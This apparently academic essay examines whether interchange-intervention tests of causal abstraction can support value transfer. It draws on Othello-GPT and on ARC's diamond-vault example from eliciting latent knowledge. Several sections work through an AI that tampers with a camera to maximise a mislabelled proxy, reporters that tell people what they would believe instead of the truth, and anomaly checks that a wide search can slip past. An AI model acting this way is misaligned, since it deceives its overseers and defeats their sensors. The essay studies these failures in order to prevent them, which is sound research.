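When an intervention creates a state that no input produces, a success is easier to interpret than a failure, whereas the reverse is usually true of swaps. If the Othello edits had failed on unnatural boards, the failure would not have shown whether the network lacked rules for such boards or the probe had found the wrong activations. But editing the wrong activations is unlikely to have produced the legal moves in at least 97% of 1,000 cases.

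A failure can still be evidence against the claim being tested if that claim already determines which activations should represent the new value. In the linear account of Othello-GPT, each square has its own directions and edits to different squares combine by addition, so the account predicts which activations represent any board, reachable or not. A failure on an unreachable board would be evidence against that account, but not against the weaker claim that the network represents the boards that ordinarily occur in its inputs.

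The main reply to the objection is that a later input may produce the state. Othello-GPT accepts any list of up to 59 moves, legal or not, and sometimes makes illegal moves itself. Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. A network that continues its own games will therefore sometimes receive a history that legal play cannot produce.

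Its activations also differ on such histories. From an illegal move onwards, they tend to change less from one move to the next. A detector based on this difference ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But Cao and colleagues make no causal claims, and they don't compare these activations with the ones that Li and colleagues wrote. The rules of Othello don't define the board after an illegal move, so a tester would have to extend the high-level model before it could make predictions for these histories.

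Changing the environment's rules can also allow an event that was impossible before. In the *MetaOthello* variant where trapped discs disappear, an occupied square can become empty again, a change Nanda and colleagues could produce only by editing. But the *MetaOthello* networks learned that variant during training, so their success doesn't show that a network trained only on ordinary Othello would cope with the new rules.

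The reply is therefore most convincing when the tester can name an input that the network might receive. In the addition example, if the network accepts (2, 2), then S = 4 can occur, and a failure there is an error in the high-level model. If no acceptable input could produce the state, a failure doesn't affect predictions about the unedited network, but it matters to anyone who plans to write that state into the network and rely on the result.

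## Comparing the tested interventions with those that value transfer needs

One plan that depends on untested states is to have an AI choose its actions by human values. Those values concern things in a human's model of the world, such as people and diamonds, but the AI predicts the future with its own model. Value transfer uses a map from the AI's model to the human's so that the AI can evaluate its predictions by human values.

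### Composing a utility function with a map

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave an early formal version. A utility function U assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is. An agent that replaces its model of the world, or ontology, faces a crisis if its utility function refers to states of the old model. For example, an agent schooled in classical physics may define its goal through the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model that has no atoms in it. De Blanc's solution is a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. If U is defined on the old states, then

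$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=U(\varphi(s))$$

is defined on the new ones. When an AI takes over human values, the human's model plays the part of the old one.

De Blanc searches numerically for φ and a map back. Each model gives the probability of every next state for every action. For each action, translating a state into the other model, predicting one step there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the original model. The two models should also predict similar observations. This resembles the two-routes requirement for abstraction, with the agent's actions in place of swaps.

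In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five places. No exact map exists between the two corridors, because crossing the old one takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four. The best of ten searches matched the old ends with the new ends and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old inner ones. The transferred utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the goal is preserved even without an exact map.

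Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, poses the problem for two agents, a person and an AI. Human values depend mostly on latent variables in a person's model of the world, which the person infers instead of observing. Someone may hope that a missing friend is living happily and never find out. An AI that maximizes people's estimates of how well things are going can therefore go wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People would rank a world lower if its news showed mass graves but would miss unreported graves, so the AI might learn that they prefer unreported killings. The "pointers problem" is to say which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what makes a correspondence correct.

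The best-known example is from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault whose AI has to protect a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a possible plan, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search then picks the plan whose predicted footage people would like best. A complicated plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. But if the predictor correctly outputs normal footage after a theft, it must represent the theft somewhere.

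Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" One possible reporter, the direct translator, maps the predictor's variables to the human's. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator searches those positions for the diamond. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases can't separate them.

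### Actions, inputs and edits

The word "intervention" has three meanings here, and the vault has an example of each.

| Meaning | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An action in the world | Someone plays a recording into the camera | What happens to the diamond |
| A change of input | The tester runs the predictor on a plan that includes the recording | What the network computes for that plan |
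| An edit of activations | The tester copies some activations from a run on another plan | How later layers use those activations |

When the AI considers a plan, it changes the predictor's input without editing any activations. A swap is therefore evidence about a plan in two cases. The first is when the plan's own input would produce the swapped state, as in the hand-built equality network. The second is when the tester has other evidence for how the copied variable responds to inputs and needs the swap only to learn what the variable affects.

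Changing the predictor's input gives information about an action if the predictor is right about that action. Accurate footage isn't enough to show that it is right, because the footage may look the same with and without the diamond. Editing activations is even further removed from taking an action, since it moves nothing in the vault unless the network controls some of the equipment.

Someone also has to decide in advance which actions count as which high-level interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) opens with a dialogue that shows why. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes to 1. Sofia objects that he also intervened on A, and she is satisfied only when a later attempt gives the result she predicted. Jørgensen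 and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when its result matches the model's prediction, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data.

A tester could make Sofia's move about the diamond. Suppose a thief takes it and the variable labelled "diamond present" doesn't change. The tester might reply that the thief also interfered with the camera, so this was not a clean case of do(diamond = absent), but the same reply could be used to defend any label.

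In the human's causal model, the diamond causes the camera image. Tampering is a hard intervention on the image, so the image no longer depends on the diamond. Tampering therefore separates a variable that follows the diamond from one that follows the image.

### A variable that follows the camera

Suppose that a variable F in the AI's network responds to the predicted camera image, but a tester reads F = 1 as "the diamond is present". The network rates a future as good if F = 1. The high-level model does so if D = 1, where D represents whether the diamond is present. Each test input describes one scenario completely, including whether a robber gets in. The camera image is accurate in every test scenario, so F equals D in all of them.

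Every swap of F therefore passes. Because the test set includes scenarios with and without the diamond, the pass even establishes constructive abstraction on these inputs, with D as the only intermediate variable. Restricting the map to linear functions or discarding unnatural states wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

The AI now chooses between two plans:

| Plan | Chance that the diamond stays (human's utility) | Chance that F = 1 (transferred utility) |
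|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond and leave the camera alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond | 0.1 | 1 |

The transferred utility ranks tampering first, so the AI tampers, and the human gets 0.1 instead of 0.9. The network's predictions about the footage are all correct, and only the label on F is wrong, as in the puzzle about two inputs that are always equal.

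One tampered scenario in the test set would expose the mistake if the tester knows the diamond is gone, but averaging the results could still hide the mistake. With 99 honest scenarios and one tampered one, there are 10,000 possible swaps. The 100 swaps that use the tampered scenario as their source fail and the rest pass, so the IIA is 99% even though the AI would still choose to tamper.

### How a search finds the untested cases

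Suppose the AI has 1,000 plans, of which 999 are honest and succeed at most 90% of the time, and one is the tampering plan. F is wrong only when the camera shows a diamond that has gone. The wrong label matters because the AI picks the plan with the highest score, which is always the tampering plan. If the AI chose plans at random, the label would rarely matter, since the chance of F being wrong would be 0.9/1,000, or 0.09%.

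Let U(a) now stand for the human's expected utility from an option a, and Û(a) for the transferred one. Let d(a) = Û(a) − U(a), which measures how far the AI overrates the option. If the AI chooses c and the best option for the human is b, then Û(c) is at least Û(b), and therefore

$$U(b)-U(c)\;\le\;d(c)-d(b)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 0.9 − 0. If the map is right about both options, the right-hand side is zero and the AI loses nothing. Any loss has to come from the AI overrating an option or underrating a better one. Testing has already removed such errors from the options it covered.

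A longer search is more likely to find an overrated option. If each untested plan independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the camera completely, a search through 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. With 5,000 plans, the chance is over 99%.

Not every error changes the choice. If tampering made the camera show the diamond only 85% of the time, the AI would guard the diamond, even though F would still be the wrong variable. So the claim in Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) that an approximate value function is "almost never good enough" seems too strong for an AI with few options, though more plausible for one that searches widely. Demski bases the claim on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it.

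More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

### How much agreement value transfer requires

Value transfer could require agreement on every high-level intervention, only on those the AI's options can bring about, or only on enough of them to rank the options correctly.

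| What has to be right | What a full pass covers | What the tester must add |
|---|---|---|
| Every high-level intervention | Realised values, on the test inputs | Values that no test input realises, and all other inputs |
| The interventions that the AI's options bring about | The options that appear in the test set | The other options, with their true outcomes |
| The ranking of those options | Nothing directly, since IIA doesn't compare options | A check on the options that score highest |

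#### Every high-level intervention

Strong abstraction covers every hard intervention on the high-level model. This requires much that value transfer doesn't need, because the AI may have no way to bring about most combinations of values. Yet F meets this standard when the inputs are limited to scenarios with an honest camera, because both values of D occur there and the rating responds to each as predicted. The standard helps only if it also covers the inputs for every plan and the high-level model has the right value of D on each of them.

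The high-level variables must also be fine-grained enough for the values in question. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that most definitions of causal abstraction break down when low-level interventions with different effects map to the same high-level one. They propose "projected abstractions", which allow for this. In the vault, putting the diamond on the pedestal and putting a convincing fake there both make the variable "a diamond is visible" true. An expected utility for that variable would depend on how often each happens, which the AI's own choices can change.

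#### The interventions that the AI's options bring about

The second requirement covers only interventions that the AI can carry out. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, study this requirement for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. They compare a detailed causal model of the problem with an abstract one, and prove a limit on how much an action's expected reward can differ between the two. The limit is the sum of two distances, each taken at its largest over the relevant interventions. The first is between the abstract model's rewards and the translated rewards of the detailed model. The second is how much the translation changes the rewards.

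In the vault example, the detailed reward is the diamond's real fate and the abstract reward is F. The translation changes nothing, so the second distance is zero. With guarding as the only option, the first distance is zero too. For rewards of 0 or 1, this distance is the square root of the probability that would have to move, so adding the tampering plan raises it to √0.9, or about 0.95, just above the actual difference of 0.9. One bad option raises the limit this far, however many others pass.

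IIA is an average, so it gives no such limit. The tester would instead have to check what each of the AI's options really does. That is feasible for two plans but not for long sequences of actions, where a test on activations was supposed to help.

#### The ranking of the options

A map can be wrong in many places and still rank the options correctly, as in de Blanc's corridor. In a review of the earlier post, Wentworth adds that a decision requires only the differences between options. If utility is a sum of terms f(X₁), f(X₂) and so on, and the decision affects only X₃, the agent can ignore every other term. This helps less with a powerful AI, whose options presumably affect many more variables.

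*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) shows how small a sufficient model can be. A Markov decision process specifies how an agent's actions change the probabilities of the next state. The paper simplifies this model by grouping states that meet or violate a chosen property for the same reasons. On several standard benchmarks, the resulting small models were enough to find near-optimal policies for the original. But someone has to state the property in terms of the original model's variables, and in the vault the difficulty is finding the variable for the diamond.

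Zennaro and colleagues prove that, even with an exact abstraction, the best action in the detailed model need not map to the best one in the abstract model. One reason is that the two models can assign different numbers to the same outcomes. Suppose that the bad, middling and good outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 in the detailed model, but 0, 0.1 and 1 in the abstract one. Option A always gives the middling outcome, and option B gives the good one 40% of the time and the bad one otherwise. B's expected value is 0.4 in both models, but A's is 0.5 in the detailed model and 0.1 in the abstract one. The best option therefore changes from A to B, although all the probabilities match. Value transfer avoids this problem if the AI applies the human's own numbers to the translated states.

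Ranking seems to be the right requirement for choosing an action, but swaps give the least direct evidence about it. A tester could run the AI's search, investigate the plans that score highest, add them to the test set and repeat. In the vault example, the first round would find the tampering plan. The procedure stops working once people can't tell what a high-scoring plan would do.

### Adding what the swaps leave out

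To get correct labels for deceptive cases, Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the outcome. Because this person knows the trick, the labels are right even when the footage misleads everyone else. These cases would rule out F. However, a reporter that makes the best possible inferences with human concepts could also pass, because a human thought of every trick in the data. That reporter could still miss a plan based on physics that no human understands.

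They also consider choosing among reporters by where in the network each reporter gets its information. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, so a penalty for relying on late variables might favor a reporter that tracks the diamond. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter of human beliefs can therefore rely on earlier variables than a truthful one.

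The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. It uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, as would F, so the proposal would eliminate F. However, a reporter could be sensitive to some other hidden difference and still be wrong about the diamond.

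#### Checking the reason for a reading

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, instead starts with cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and looks for an explanation of how the predictor arrives at that footage. The AI then checks whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a new plan. Normally, the image stays the same from frame to frame because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

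Under this approach, the AI could discard any plan with an abnormal explanation, so F wouldn't have to be right about tampering. The AI would then choose guarding and get 0.9. The center didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", but suggested that causal scrubbing might provide one.

The check has to work even when the AI searches through many plans. If it misses 1% of tampering plans, and the AI considers 100 of them with independent chances of a miss, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and that plan would have the highest score.

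The center suggests testing such methods in small worlds where researchers know the truth. In one, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in a grid, in view of two cameras that report only color. A robot can push the diamond and some rocks around, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. The method must distinguish runs where the diamond stayed in place from runs where the robot pushed objects of the same color and weight into position.

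#### Choosing concepts that any model must contain

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts. It assumes that both agents predict the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variables account for all the dependence between the two. The first agent can then be sure exactly when each observation alone determines its concept. The condition is necessary because the other agent might use X₁ itself, or X₂ itself, as its latent variable. An approximate version of the theorem also holds. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which an observer can work out from either of two separate portions of the gas.

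With two cameras that nobody has tampered with, "the diamond is present" may meet this condition. But "both cameras show a diamond" meets it equally well, since the two variables agree whenever there is no tampering. The guarantee applies to the distribution of observations that the agents share. If the AI's plan changes that distribution, we can no longer use the theorem to tell which of the two variables the human cares about.

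### States in which human values may be undefined

In the cases so far, the human has had a definite opinion about every outcome. Wentworth doubts that people always do, because their values refer to things in their own models of the world, and some of those things may not exist. For example, an AI can't make ghosts happy if there are no ghosts. Demski imagines a community that justifies honesty, diligence and family loyalty by the wishes of its ancestors' ghosts. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they could keep these values, drop them, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, so no existing utility function gives the answer.

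The same can happen with a more ordinary concept. Suppose people think of depression as one thing, while an AI's model has only a set of interacting causes and symptoms. Demski points out that there may be no good translation, and would prefer a method that fails gracefully to one that always uses the best translation available. The AI could also aim for estimates that people have good reason to trust more than their own, as they might trust a psychiatrist's.

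On this view, the first requirement in the table asks for too much, because the map has no right value to give for some states. Christiano and colleagues think that an AI may not need one. They argue that something has already gone wrong by the time it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, so the AI only has to recognize that it is leaving the ordinary cases. For example, it may be unclear whether a chair is the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece, but it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it.

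The argument is reasonable for very strange states, but it doesn't excuse F, because a stolen diamond and a rigged camera are easy to understand and the owner has a clear opinion about them. Christiano and colleagues also concede that their narrow questions would miss subtle manipulation, such as a ten-second advertisement that changes someone's values years later without anything in that person's life ever looking ambiguous. They tentatively suggest comparing many possible futures that look equally good in advance, and distrusting a conclusion that the person reaches in only a few of them.

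An AI also has to handle states whose value is undefined. If it gives them a default utility above 0.9, it will prefer them to guarding the diamond. A very low default makes it avoid them, which is safer in the vault but could rule out any plan with even a small chance of an unfamiliar result.

### Whether any science offers more

One could object that this standard is unfair to interchange tests, since every experiment tries some interventions and not others. Nobody rejects a drug trial because it left out doses that no doctor would prescribe. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that attempts to falsify a causal model always depend on assumptions about which actions count as which interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines abstraction relative to a chosen set of queries, and notes that researchers don't agree on which definition suits which situation. So a pass relative to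 stated interventions may be all that any science can offer.

This is a good defence of the test, but value transfer uses the result in an unusual way. Doctors mostly stay within the doses that the trial covered. An AI that maximizes a transferred utility is more like a doctor who extends the trial's dose curve and prescribes the dose with the best predicted effect, however far that is from the doses tested.

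A relative pass can therefore be enough if the AI's options stay within what the test covered. In the vault example, the AI's designers could remove every plan that affects the camera, and F would then rank the rest correctly. But this would also remove some good plans, such as one that moves the camera to make room for a stronger door and has a 0.95 probability of keeping the diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry that AIs pursuing plans nobody understands may be very effective, in which case someone may deploy one despite the risks.
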